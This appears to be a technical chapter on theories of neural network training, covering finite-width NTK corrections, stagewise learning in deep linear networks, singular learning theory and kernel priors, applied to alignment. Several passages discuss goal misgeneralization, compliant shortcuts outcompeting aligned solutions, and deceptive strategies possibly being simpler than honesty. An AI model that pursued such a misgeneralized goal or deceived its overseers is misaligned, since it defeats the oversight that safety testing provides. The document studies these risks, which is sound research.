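Vitaly Ginzburg showed in 1960 how to use mean-field theory to find where mean-field theory fails. The theory ignores fluctuations around the average, but its own formulas are enough to estimate how large they are. Let $t$ be the distance from $T_c$ as a fraction of $T_c$, and let each spin interact with others up to $R$ grid spacings away. Near $T_c$, spins fluctuate together in regions of width about $R\,t^{-1/2}$. In $d$ dimensions, the squared fluctuation of the average over such a region, divided by $m^2$, is of order

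$$\frac{t^{(d-4)/2}}{R^{d}}.$$

Above four dimensions this ratio goes to zero at the critical temperature, so mean-field theory gives the right exponents. Below four dimensions the ratio grows, and the theory fails once it reaches about 1. In three dimensions that happens at $t\approx R^{-6}$, so doubling the range of the interaction makes the region of failure 64 times narrower. In ordinary superconductors, the corresponding length is so large that mean-field theory works at practically every temperature an experimenter can reach. Ginzburg's criterion shows where the theory fails but doesn't supply the correct answer there.

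Averaging works badly on a square grid because a point's four neighbours can easily differ from the average. A neuron in a wide network receives input from every neuron in the layer below, so the average is much more reliable. This is why theorists expect expansions in the inverse of the width to work for networks.

### A gap that no correction reveals

An ordinary metal can absorb arbitrarily small amounts of energy. A superconductor has a minimum, the energy gap $\Delta$. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer explained it in 1957 by a weak attraction that binds electrons into pairs. If $g$ is the strength of the attraction as a pure number, and $\omega$ is a typical frequency of the vibrations that cause it, then

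$$\Delta \approx 2\hbar\omega\,e^{-1/g}.$$

For $g=0.2$ the exponential is about 0.007, which is small but has easily measurable effects. However, $e^{-1/g}$ and all its derivatives go to zero as $g$ goes to zero, so every term of its Taylor series around $g=0$ is zero. Someone who started from the ordinary metal and added corrections in powers of $g$ would predict no gap at any order. To find the gap, Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer had to start from a different state, in which the electrons were already paired.

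The warning sign in this case appears in other quantities. As the metal cools, some of their corrections grow in proportion to $g\ln(\hbar\omega/k_BT)$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, and stop being small just where superconductivity sets in. A small coupling is therefore not enough to justify an expansion. One also has to check that the corrections stay small under the actual conditions and that the expansion starts from the right kind of state.

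### What to ask of a linear theory

For a pendulum at 20°, physicists know that $\theta_0^2$ has to be small and can calculate the leading error in terms of it. They have also tested the theory where it should begin to fail. Lima and Arun used a laser and a light sensor to time a lead weight swinging on 1.5 metres of sewing thread at angles up to 90°. In older stopwatch measurements, air drag had made the periods too long above 35°. Such extra effects are common in tests near the limits of a theory. Similarly, the linearized image classifiers in the lazy-training experiments never finished fitting their training data, which made the linear theory look worse than it was.

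A safety guarantee could use an error term in the same way. In the earlier example, the network $f(x)=b\,(a_1x_1+a_2x_2)$ started from $b=1$, $a_1=0$, $a_2=1$. Training it on an unrelated task shifted a protected output that the linearized model held fixed at 1. With small steps, $b^2-a_1^2$ keeps its initial value of 1 throughout training. If the task requires an output of $y$, the protected output therefore ends at

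$$b=\sqrt{\frac{1+\sqrt{1+4y^2}}{2}}\approx 1+\frac{y^2}{2}.$$

| Output required by the task | Protected output, linearized model | With the leading correction | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.125 | 1.099 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.60 |

A developer with only the linear theorem could not tell that the last row differs from the first. With the correction, the developer would know that the guarantee is accurate to half a percent for a small change and useless for a large one. The correction overestimates the error at $y=2$, but it is still usable as a warning.

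### Depth divided by width

The best-developed candidate for a network's small parameter comes from *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021), a book based on research with Boris Hanin. Roberts and Yaida begin with the full Taylor series of the trained network around its random starting weights. With NTK scaling, only the initial function and the gradient term survive at infinite width. They then add corrections in powers of $1/n$, where $n$ is the width. The correction of order $1/n$ requires only derivatives up to the third, because higher ones contribute at order $1/n^2$ or smaller. At this order, unlike in the infinite-width limit, the hidden representations change during training and the result depends on the learning algorithm.

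The size of these corrections depends on depth as well as width, because random variation compounds from layer to layer. Take a fully connected network with the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With the usual random starting weights, each layer multiplies the squared size of its activations by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $5/n$. The average of the squared factor is $1+5/n$, so after $L$ layers the average has become

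$$\left(1+\frac5n\right)^{L}\approx e^{5L/n}.$$

With 10 layers of 1,000 neurons this is 1.05, and the network's size is nearly predictable. With 200 layers it is 2.7, and with 1,000 layers it is nearly 150.

Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the NTK has the same problem. For a single input $x$, the average of $K(x,x)^2$ over random starting weights, divided by the square of the average of $K(x,x)$, is $e^{5L/n}$ up to constant factors. Widening a network therefore does not make its kernel predictable if the depth grows in proportion. They also calculated how much the kernel changes in the first training step on one example. Apart from the learning rate, the change relative to the kernel itself is of order

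$$\frac{L^2}{n\,n_0}\,e^{5L/n},$$

where $n_0$ is the number of input coordinates. At fixed depth this shrinks as $1/n$, in agreement with Jacot and colleagues' theorem, but it does not shrink if depth, width and input size all grow together. Hanin and Nica conjectured that networks with a small but nonzero $L/n$ learn features weakly while remaining stable enough to train.

Roberts and Yaida use the ratio $r=L/n$ as their small parameter. If $r$ is close to zero, the infinite-width description is reasonably accurate. If $r$ is small but not negligible, the first correction should be accurate. If $r$ is large, networks differ so much from one random initialization to the next that no such description works.

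They also estimate where the expansion stops being useful, much as Ginzburg did for magnets. They calculate how much information one half of the last layer's neurons carries about the other half before training. The leading term grows with depth and the next one reduces it, so there is a maximum, at

$$r^*=\frac{4}{(20+3n_L)\,\nu},$$

where $n_L$ is the number of outputs and $\nu$ depends on the nonlinearity. For ten outputs and a width of 1,000, the formula allows about 16 layers with ReLU ($\nu=5$) and 120 with tanh ($\nu=2/3$). The numbers are rough, since they describe untrained networks and rest on the intuition that shared information is desirable. More recently, *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) introduced diagrams, adapted from particle physics, for calculating finite-width corrections to the NTK.

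GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so $r$ was about 0.008. We can't conclude from this small value that a linear theory describes such models well, because the formulas are for plain fully connected networks and transformers have other components. These include residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and, according to Roberts and Yaida, can make greater depth workable.

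A more serious problem is that $r$ measures the distance from one particular limit. A network with the maximal update parameterization learns features even at infinite width, where $r$ is zero. The NTK limit is the wrong starting point for such a network, as the ordinary metal was for superconductivity, and a small $r$ is no reason to trust a linearized model.

The amount of data matters too. The kernel limit takes the width to infinity with the dataset fixed, but Simon and colleagues note that real models are trained on far more examples than they have neurons in a layer. If width and data grow together, the outcome can depend on their ratio. An infinitely wide model with a fixed dataset can fit the data perfectly, so it cannot reproduce how error falls as real models get larger.

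None of these formulas applies directly to fine-tuning, because they assume random starting weights and fine-tuning starts from pretrained ones. One can instead compute Chizat and colleagues' $\kappa$ at the pretrained weights or measure the kernel drift, but either result would apply only to that model, that data and that size of change.

### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that theory built from such pieces will become a proper science, which they call **learning mechanics**. It would describe how training moves a network through the space of possible weights, as classical mechanics describes how forces move objects. They want it to predict aggregate quantities, such as the loss, in typical cases, whereas older learning theory mostly proved worst-case bounds.

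They are optimistic partly because networks are easy to study. Researchers know the exact equations of training and can record every weight and activation, which physicists could never do with the molecules of a gas. Networks are complex, but physics has ways of dealing with complexity. Deep linear networks and kernel regression would serve the field as the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom serve physics, as solvable cases that show what to look for elsewhere. Infinite width would correspond to the infinite number of particles behind the ideal gas law, which works well for real gases in finite containers.

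The Discretization Hypothesis, as Simon and colleagues call it, is that a real network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, like a computer's approximation of a smooth flow on a grid. They acknowledge that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it. They say that a general benefit of finite size, if there were no other way to get it, would refute the hypothesis.

Lazy training has been compared to elastic deformation, and rich training to plastic deformation. Under a small force, a material deforms in proportion to the force and its atoms keep their arrangement. Under a larger force, the response is no longer proportional and the internal structure changes. Hooke's law, the rule of proportional stretching, doesn't give the force at which a steel bar will bend permanently, and linear theories of networks similarly don't give the point at which they stop applying.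 Engineers test samples to find that force, then keep loads well below it. The equivalent for alignment would be to increase fine-tuning until a behaviour departs from its linear prediction, and to record the kernel drift at that point.

Some of the programme's results hold for real networks. The best learning rate falls as a model gets wider under standard settings, but stays almost constant under the maximal update parameterization, so developers can tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Simon and colleagues also report that, for several optimizers that use the whole dataset at each step, a smooth flow with a penalty on the curvature of the loss reproduces the full course of training in realistic networks.

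### Objections and replies

Some AI safety researchers think that this falls well short of a theory of deep learning. They object that the theory has mostly explained facts that experimenters had already found and has contributed little to building language models. The main exception is the learning-rate result, which they argue experiments or a very simple toy model could have produced. They point to sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activations into interpretable features. Sparse autoencoders grew out of toy models that used much less mathematics, and at least one leading developer has used them in production.

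Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that sciences usually take decades to develop, and that theorists now have far more phenomena to explain and far better ways to check their answers. They concede that a theory of whole language models is a long way off, but they expect useful theories of parts of the process before then. They say some already exist, including kernel-based methods for tracing behaviour to training data.

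The critics also point out that learning mechanics is not meant to recover the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model. Simon and colleagues largely agree. They compare their subject to physics, the study of networks' internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, and they think all three are necessary. This limits what learning mechanics can do for alignment, because a model that behaves dangerously on one input in a million can have almost the same average loss as one that never does. Even an excellent theory of average loss could fail to distinguish them. Halverson describes a physicist's standard of rigour for networks, which puts mechanisms and toy models ahead of theorems. This standard is better suited to finding possible failures than to guaranteeing that there are none.

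Another objection is that the missing theory is a theory of data. Writing Ruby and writing Python are obviously similar tasks, but nobody knows how to derive that similarity from the loss functions alone. Some critics conclude from the gap between today's sophisticated theory and frontier models that the important structure lies in the data. Others answer that how a model generalizes also depends on the biases of its architecture and training, and that a useful theory of data may not exist. Simon and colleagues want a theory of both. Both matter to the claim that unrelated fine-tuning leaves safety training intact, because that claim depends on the kernel between two kinds of text, and so on what a pretrained model treats as related.

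Finally, AI might work out the theory before people do. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues thought that AI working alone was unlikely to solve deep learning theory suddenly, and that expert humans would stay involved. Progress since then has weakened this reply. Halverson notes that only a month later, an OpenAI reasoning model produced a counterexample to a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Simon and colleagues also reply that somebody has to oversee AI systems unless people are willing to let them police themselves, and that a theory humans can follow would help with that even if an AI discovered it.

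## Deep linear networks and the order in which skills are learned

Of the solvable models that Simon and colleagues want to build on, the deep linear network bears most directly on when a model acquires an ability. If it starts from small weights, it learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first, with long plateaus between quick transitions. If large networks learn this way too, a dangerous ability or an unwanted disposition could appear quickly after a long period in which tests found no sign of it. But the order would be predictable, so developers would know what to test for next.

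### One mode at a time

Saxe and colleagues solved the case of two layers, $f(x)=W_2W_1x$. Suppose that the inputs are whitened, which means that their coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable, so that $\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ is the identity matrix. Apart from a constant, the squared loss then depends on the data only through the correlation matrix $C=\sum_i y_ix_i^\top$, and gradient descent with very small steps becomes

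$$\tau\frac{dW_1}{dt}=W_2^\top(C-W_2W_1),\qquad \tau\frac{dW_2}{dt}=(C-W_2W_1)W_1^\top,$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate.

The singular value decomposition splits $C$ into modes, $C=\sum_k s_k\,p_kq_k^\top$. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs, $q_k$, to one pattern in the outputs, $p_k$, with a strength $s_k$. If the starting weights line up with these patterns, they stay lined up, and the matrix equations separate into one pair for each mode:

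$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly each layer carries the mode. If they start equal they stay equal, and their product $u=ab$ obeys

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u),\qquad\text{so}\qquad u(t)=\frac{s}{1+(s/u_0-1)\,e^{-2st/\tau}}.$$

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The mode grows exponentially from its starting value $u_0$ and then levels off at $s$. It reaches half its final value at

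$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right).$$

The two-weight network that took about 3.5 units of time to get halfway was a single mode of strength 1.

| Strength of the mode | Half-time, $u_0=0.001$ | Half-time, $u_0=10^{-6}$ | Half-time with one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.90 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 6.91 | 0.69 |

When the stronger mode is half learned from $u_0=0.001$, the weaker one has reached less than 1% of its final value. The rise from 10% to 90% takes $(\tau/s)\ln 9$, or about 2.2 for the weaker mode with $\tau=1$, whatever the starting value. Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the wait before the rise without slowing the rise itself, so the step looks sharper.

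A single layer trained from zero learns every mode at the same relative rate, so the stages come from multiplying one layer by the next. A linearized model of the two-layer network has no stages here either, because its kernel stays at its small starting value for every mode. When the inputs are not whitened, kernel methods learn some patterns before others, but without the initial plateau.

Suppose the network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, each a separate input. The two animals share three properties, as do the two plants, and each item has one property of its own. The correlation matrix then has two modes of strength $\sqrt7\approx2.65$, one for animals and one for plants, and two of strength 1 for the differences within each pair. Starting from $u_0=0.001$, the strong modes are half learned at time 1.5, approximately, and the weak ones at time 3.45. In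 between, the network's output for the canary is close to the average of canary and salmon, so it includes both gills and singing at about half strength. This systematic error disappears only when the network learns the weaker modes.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Real inputs are not whitened, so $s$ also depends on how much the input pattern varies, and a common pattern that matters little can be learned before a rare one that matters a lot. The modes also generally interact, and no formula this simple describes them.

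Random starting weights don't line up exactly with the modes, but in Saxe and colleagues' simulations, small random weights produced learning curves close to those the formula predicts. They also trained a network with a tanh nonlinearity on data arranged in a tree of categories, and it learned the modes in the same order and along similar curves.

The assumption of infinitely small steps seems to matter less. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) studies networks whose weights act on each input coordinate separately. It proves that gradient descent, with or without random batches, ends near the solution that infinitely small steps would reach, with an error proportional to the step size. When training starts from small weights, this solution uses few of the inputs. The theorem describes the end of training, so it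 does not establish the order in which the network starts using those inputs.

The assumption of small starting weights describes fine-tuning poorly. Suppose pretraining has already brought the mode of strength 1 to 0.3, while the mode of strength 4 still starts at 0.001. The weaker mode then reaches half its final value at time 0.42 and the stronger one at 1.04, so strength alone no longer determines the order. In *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, Braun, Dominé and colleagues derived the exact training curves for deep linear networks whose starting weights already encode something. Theory can therefore handle this case, but only if one knows what the weights encode.

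The choice of optimizer can also reverse the order. Muon, which DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, changes each gradient matrix so that all its nonzero singular values are about equal. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analysed a simplified version in deep linear networks. In this version, every mode's $a$ and $b$ grow at the same constant rate, so their product grows as $t^2$ and reaches $s$ at a time proportional to $\sqrt s$. A mode of strength 4 takes twice as long to complete as a mode of strength 1, so the weaker mode finishes first.

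They then trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits, once with the full Muon and once with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Each image contained one bright pixel whose position indicated the correct digit. The network relied on the digit's shape alone for much longer with gradient descent than with Muon, and with Muon it eventually relied more on the pixel than on the shape. But when they made the pixel bright enough to be the stronger pattern, the network trained with Muon was better at reading digits without the pixel, so neither optimizer is safer in general against such shortcuts.

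The order of learning also affected what a network learned. In another of their experiments, seven input formats and seven output formats all encoded the same four-number task, and a linear network trained on only 14 of the 49 possible pairings. Gradient descent found a shared representation that also worked for the 35 unseen pairings. Simplified Muon fitted the training pairs just as well, but it did so by memorizing each one and failed on the unseen ones.

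### Stages in nonlinear networks

Kalimeris and colleagues found that early in training, a simple linear classifier can account for most of a nonlinear network's predictions (reviewed in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, 2025). The network learns more complicated functions later.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a common explanation for simplicity bias in several architectures. Training passes near a series of saddle points, where the gradient vanishes although the loss could still fall. At each saddle point, the network computes something that a smaller network could compute. As training moves away from that point, another unit comes into use: a neuron in a fully connected network, a kernel (a small image filter) in a convolutional network, an attention head in an attention-based model,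 or a mode in a linear network.

Less has been proved about deep nonlinear networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) examines how a network with small weights leaves its first saddle, at zero. In the best direction of escape, the largest singular value of the weights in layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as large as any other, which is a factor of 2 in the sixteenth layer. In the deeper layers, the first thing such a network learns is therefore close to a single mode. The proof doesn't extend to the later saddles.

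A network can make steady progress while its loss stays flat. In one standard test, a network must determine whether the number of ones among a few relevant bits is odd or even, without being told which bits are relevant. The loss stays flat for a long time and then drops abruptly. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) summarizes earlier work that traced the drop to a signal about the relevant bits, which had grown gradually while the loss was flat.

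Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated what the very first gradient step does to the hidden layers. They used the mean-field scaling, in which features move even at infinite width. Let $K_x$ be the matrix of inner products between the $n$ training inputs, divided by the input dimension, and let $y$ contain their targets. Before training, the corresponding matrix for the activations in every layer is also $K_x$. After one step with learning rate $\eta$, layer $\ell$ has

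$$K_x+\frac{\eta^2d_\ell}{n^2}\,K_x\,y\,y^\top K_x,\qquad d_\ell=\frac{\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)}{6}.$$

The added term makes two inputs more alike if their neighbours have targets of the same sign, and less alike if the signs differ. Since $d_1=1$ and $d_{10}=385$, the tenth layer changes 385 times as much as the first.

To test whether the new features help, Bhandarkar and Hanin used them for kernel regression with a small constant added to the diagonal. The constant shrinks the predictions, and the new features scale them all back up by the same factor. This partly corrects the shrinkage but also amplifies noise. It can lower the error if the inputs vary most along one direction and the target depends on that direction. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, no learning rate or depth makes the new features better than the original ones with a well-chosen constant.

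The hidden layers thus begin to adapt to the task at the first step. However, the calculation covers only one step and one output, so it can't show a network learning several skills in order.

Language models also develop in stages. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked small transformers through training, including a two-layer language model. Such models first learn which token (a word or piece of a word) tends to follow the one before it, then longer sequences, and later induction, which is copying whatever came after an earlier occurrence of the same token. This fits the prediction that models learn strong, simple patterns first. In a large model, the overall loss can still fall smoothly because it combines the effects of many skills learned at different times, so a developer who watches only the loss could miss all the individual transitions.

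### Stages as changes in the preferred solution

**Singular learning theory**, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, explains stages without following the path of training. It concerns the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over weights that favours settings in proportion to how well they fit $n$ examples. A region of weight space can have high probability because its best setting fits very well, or because it contains a large volume of settings that fit almost as well. To leading order, the negative logarithm of its unnormalized probability is

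$$F=nL+\lambda\ln n,$$

where $L$ is the average loss at the region's best point and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. The volume of weights with a loss within $\epsilon$ of that point shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$. A broad basin has a small $\lambda$, and the theory counts its solution as simple.

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a coefficient 10 higher. The two are equally probable when $n/\ln n=10/0.01$, which gives about 9,100 examples. The odds are roughly 19,000 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 8,000 examples, and about 2,700 to 1 in favour of the complex one at 10,000. The smaller terms would change these numbers, but the switch is abrupt because $n$ multiplies the difference in loss.

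Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this to argue that even a perfect specification of good behaviour may not be enough for alignment. The aligned solution would have the lowest loss, but it might need to represent many exceptions and fine moral distinctions, while a shortcut that complies on most training inputs could be much simpler. With limited data, the posterior would then favour the shortcut. They add that developers often compress a finished model to run it on smaller devices, which trades accuracy for simplicity and could make the problem worse.

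Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions. Regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, replaces loss. They tested the theory on a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In 40% of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere.

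| Phase | What the mouse does | Estimated $\lambda$, average of 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

Regret fell abruptly at each transition as the estimated complexity rose. A developer who stopped training in phase 2 would have had a competent agent with the wrong goal, which is known as goal misgeneralization. However, many runs skipped phase 2 when the agent discounted future rewards less steeply.

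The theorem is about a posterior, but the mouse learned by gradient descent, and Elliott and colleagues leave the exact relation between the two as an open problem. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also acknowledge that gradient descent does not necessarily find the most probable weights under the posterior. The experiment shows that gradient descent can produce the stages one would expect from the posterior, but a sequence of saddles could also produce them.

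### Where the two accounts disagree

Both accounts predict that a deep linear network learns stronger modes first if each mode adds about the same complexity. They differ on what changes the order and timing.

| Change or comparison | Deep linear dynamics | Singular learning theory |
|---|---|---|
| Start from larger weights | Plateaus shorten or disappear | No change to leading order |
| Use a different optimizer | The order can reverse | No change, since the posterior doesn't depend on the optimizer |
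| Train longer on the same small dataset | Weaker patterns eventually arrive | The simple solution can remain the more probable one |
| Mode of strength 1 against mode of strength 4, from $u_0=0.001$ | 3.3 times the training time | About 16 times the data, apart from a logarithm |

The factor of 16 arises because a mode lowers the squared loss by an amount proportional to $s^2$.

The Muon experiments support the dynamical account, because the order of learning changed while the data and the network stayed the same. But *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that the amount of data matters too. It treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the data the rule fails to explain, which gives a trade-off much like Watanabe's. In its tests, networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features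 as the dataset grew, in the same order as an ideal compressor would. More data often means more training steps, so the cleanest test would vary the number of distinct examples while keeping the number of steps fixed.

It also matters for alignment whether later training preserves earlier behaviour. In the solvable linear case, a network never loses a mode it has learned, so later stages only add to earlier ones. Under singular learning theory, however, a new solution can replace the old one entirely. Carroll and colleagues, cited by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, found that transformers trained on small regression problems first approached a solution that generalized and then moved to one that memorized the training tasks. If such replacement is common, a safety test passed at an early stage gives less assurance about later behaviour.

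A network can also change internally with little change in its behaviour. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues found that the mouse's network kept reorganizing and simplifying in phase 3, while its policy stayed almost the same.

### What a developer could forecast

The mechanism behind the greedy order and the plateaus carries over, at least in small networks. In the linear theory, a network learns strong patterns first because each mode grows in proportion to its current size. The Muon optimizer removes that advantage, and when Dragutinović and colleagues used it to train a nonlinear image network, the order of learning shifted in the expected direction. The transfer is qualitative, and the evidence for language models is mostly observational and comes from models much smaller than those in use.

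The timing doesn't carry over to large networks, and nobody can convert half-times from deep linear networks into training steps for a transformer. Even among deep linear networks, adding a third layer raises the half-time of a mode of strength 1 from 3.45 to about 9.1 when the starting product is 0.001. If the product starts at $10^{-6}$ instead, the half-time doubles with two layers but rises to about 99 with three.

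The theory also can't predict which features a real model will form. In a linear network, one can list the modes and their strengths from the data before training. A nonlinear network can form many other features, and their strengths depend on what it has already learned. "Simple first" is not precise enough to predict them, because, as *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out, researchers use several measures of simplicity that are not equivalent. A deceptive strategy might be simpler than honesty by one measure and more complex by another.

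Measuring a pattern that has already begun to grow may be more practical. In the linear theory, the mode of strength 1 grows from 0.7% of its final value at time 1 to 5% at time 2. Extending that exponential growth predicts that the mode will be half learned at about time 3.2, close to the true 3.45. A developer who could measure a disposition inside a model this early would have some warning before it affected behaviour, but would first have to know what to look for.

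## Kernel and Gaussian-process accounts of which solution training finds

We could more easily know what to look for if theory could predict which of the many networks that fit the training data a training run will produce. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 forum post that draws alignment lessons from kernel theory, begins with an agent trained to fetch a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. Because the data didn't distinguish the two goals, the outcome depended on the network's prior, meaning its bias toward some solutions over others that fit equally well. The risk that an assistant ends up with unwanted goals depends on the same kind of bias, and kernel theory lets one calculate that bias.

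### What a fixed kernel prefers

One can write a kernel as a sum,

$$K(x,x')=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\phi_i(x)\,\phi_i(x').$$

The functions $\phi_i$ are its eigenfunctions. They are uncorrelated with one another over the distribution of inputs, and a target function is a weighted sum of them. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the kernel favours $\phi_i$. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, calculated how much of each eigenfunction kernel regression recovers from $n$ examples. Averaged over training sets, it is the fraction

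$$\mathcal L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa},\qquad\text{where }\kappa\text{ solves}\qquad n=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}+\frac{\delta}{\kappa}$$

and $\delta$ is the constant added to the diagonal of the kernel matrix. (This $\kappa$ is unrelated to the laziness measure of Chizat and colleagues.) It acts as a threshold that falls as the data grow. Regression learns eigenfunctions with eigenvalues far above it almost completely and those far below it hardly at all.

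| Eigenvalue | $\kappa=0.01$ | $\kappa=0.001$ | $\kappa=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

How quickly $\kappa$ falls depends on all the eigenvalues together. If they are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, with $\delta=0$, the three columns correspond to about 15, 50 and 160 examples.

When $\delta=0$, the fractions add up to exactly $n$. Each new example therefore adds one unit of learning, divided among the eigenfunctions, and a kernel that is better at some functions must be worse at others. This conservation law is an exact theorem. The formula for the individual fractions relies on an approximation, but it matched experiments well, both for kernel regression and for trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons. The tests used artificial targets and two-class image problems.

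Kernel regression can have a higher expected error after training on a few examples than after training on none. When the kernel's eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the first examples raise the expected error for every target eigenfunction except the one with eigenvalue 1, because regression fits those examples partly with functions that are easier to learn than the target.

The formula assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, which is not true of the coin. But one can apply kernel regression to that case directly. Let $c=1$ if a location has the coin, let $r=1$ if it is the end of the level, and suppose the kernel is $0.1\,cc'+rr'$. The two cues always coincide in training, where the desired output is 1 if both are present. Kernel regression then gives

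$$f(c,r)=\frac{0.1\,c+r}{1.1},$$

so it responds to the end alone with 0.91 and to the coin alone with 0.09. More examples of the same kind change nothing. Rather than choosing one goal, the kernel mixes them in proportion to their weights.

A network whose features can change favours the stronger cue more heavily than the kernel predicts. In an example where each cue has its own pair of weights, both products start at 0.001, and the inputs are scaled so that the starting kernel still favours the end by ten to one. The response to the stronger cue grows faster throughout training, which stops with a response of 0.997 to the end and 0.003 to the coin. The kernel correctly predicts which cue is preferred but overstates the weaker one's share thirtyfold.

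### Why this is not a preference for short programs

Suppose an input has $d$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the target is their product. This is the parity function, the odd-or-even task described earlier with every bit relevant, and a one-line program computes it.

For the kernel of a fully connected network, the eigenfunctions on these inputs are the products of subsets of the bits, and the eigenvalue depends only on the size of the subset. There are $2^{d-1}$ products of an odd number of bits. If $d$ is odd, the product of all $d$ bits is one of them and has the smallest eigenvalue among them, so regression learns the smallest fraction of it. Since the fractions learned of all the eigenfunctions add up to at most $n$, that smallest fraction is at most $n/2^{d-1}$.

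With 21 bits and 10,000 examples, regression learns less than 1% of the parity function. Learning half of it takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs. A program that returns the first bit is about as short as the parity program, but its function has the largest eigenvalue in the group. Simon, Dickens and colleagues prove the bound for any kernel that treats all rotations of the input alike, so the bound doesn't depend on details of the architecture.

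### From kernels to a prior over functions

A network with randomly drawn weights computes a random function. As its width goes to infinity, its outputs on any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, which makes the function a **Gaussian process**. The covariance between two outputs is again a kernel, in this case that of the random feature model. Discarding every draw that does not fit the training data leaves the posterior, whose average prediction matches that of kernel regression with the same kernel. The NTK can also serve as the covariance, as in *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*.

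The post turns this into a test for any proposed generalization. List the training and test inputs together, let $\lambda_i$ and $u_i$ be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of their kernel matrix, and let $y$ be a candidate set of labels. Then

$$\log p(y)=\text{constant}-\frac12\sum_i\frac{(u_i\cdot y)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Labels that depend on eigenvectors with small eigenvalues are improbable. One fixes the training labels and compares different labels for the test inputs.

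The post concludes that this tells us "not too much" about alignment. Its eigenfunctions were mostly sine waves, and nobody knows how to express "this network is deceptive" in terms of sine waves. A reader replied that the sine waves result from symmetry in the inputs, which were evenly spaced points on a line. Realistic data could have more meaningful eigenfunctions, but those would still describe outputs rather than goals. The post also suggests checking whether the kernel treats a lion in snow as more similar to a husky in snow or to a lion in grass. This check is more practical because it would show in advance whether a network is likely to rely on the background.

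In the comments on the post, its authors reported predictions that failed. They had trained a three-layer network on five points, and the prior favoured a much higher value at one test input than the network produced. The most probable value under a Gaussian posterior is the kernel regression prediction, so either the network did not behave as its kernel predicts or the calculation was wrong. They suspected that they had made a mistake.

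### The dispute over features

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* argues that neural tangent kernel (NTK) and Gaussian-process (GP) models leave out feature learning, which it considers essential. In the NTK's infinite-width limit, hidden neurons don't change during training, so a neuron that detects cars would have to exist before training. Conditioning a Gaussian process on data doesn't change the distribution of the hidden neurons' functions either. The post concludes that neither model can explain transfer learning, in which features learned on one task make another task easier.

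The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected in the comments that hidden neurons should be able to change for the same reason the output does. He accepted the proof that individual neurons don't change, but suggested that the useful features might be combinations of many neurons, which can change. He also pointed out that earlier training alters the function that new training starts from, which affects the solution wherever the new data don't determine it.

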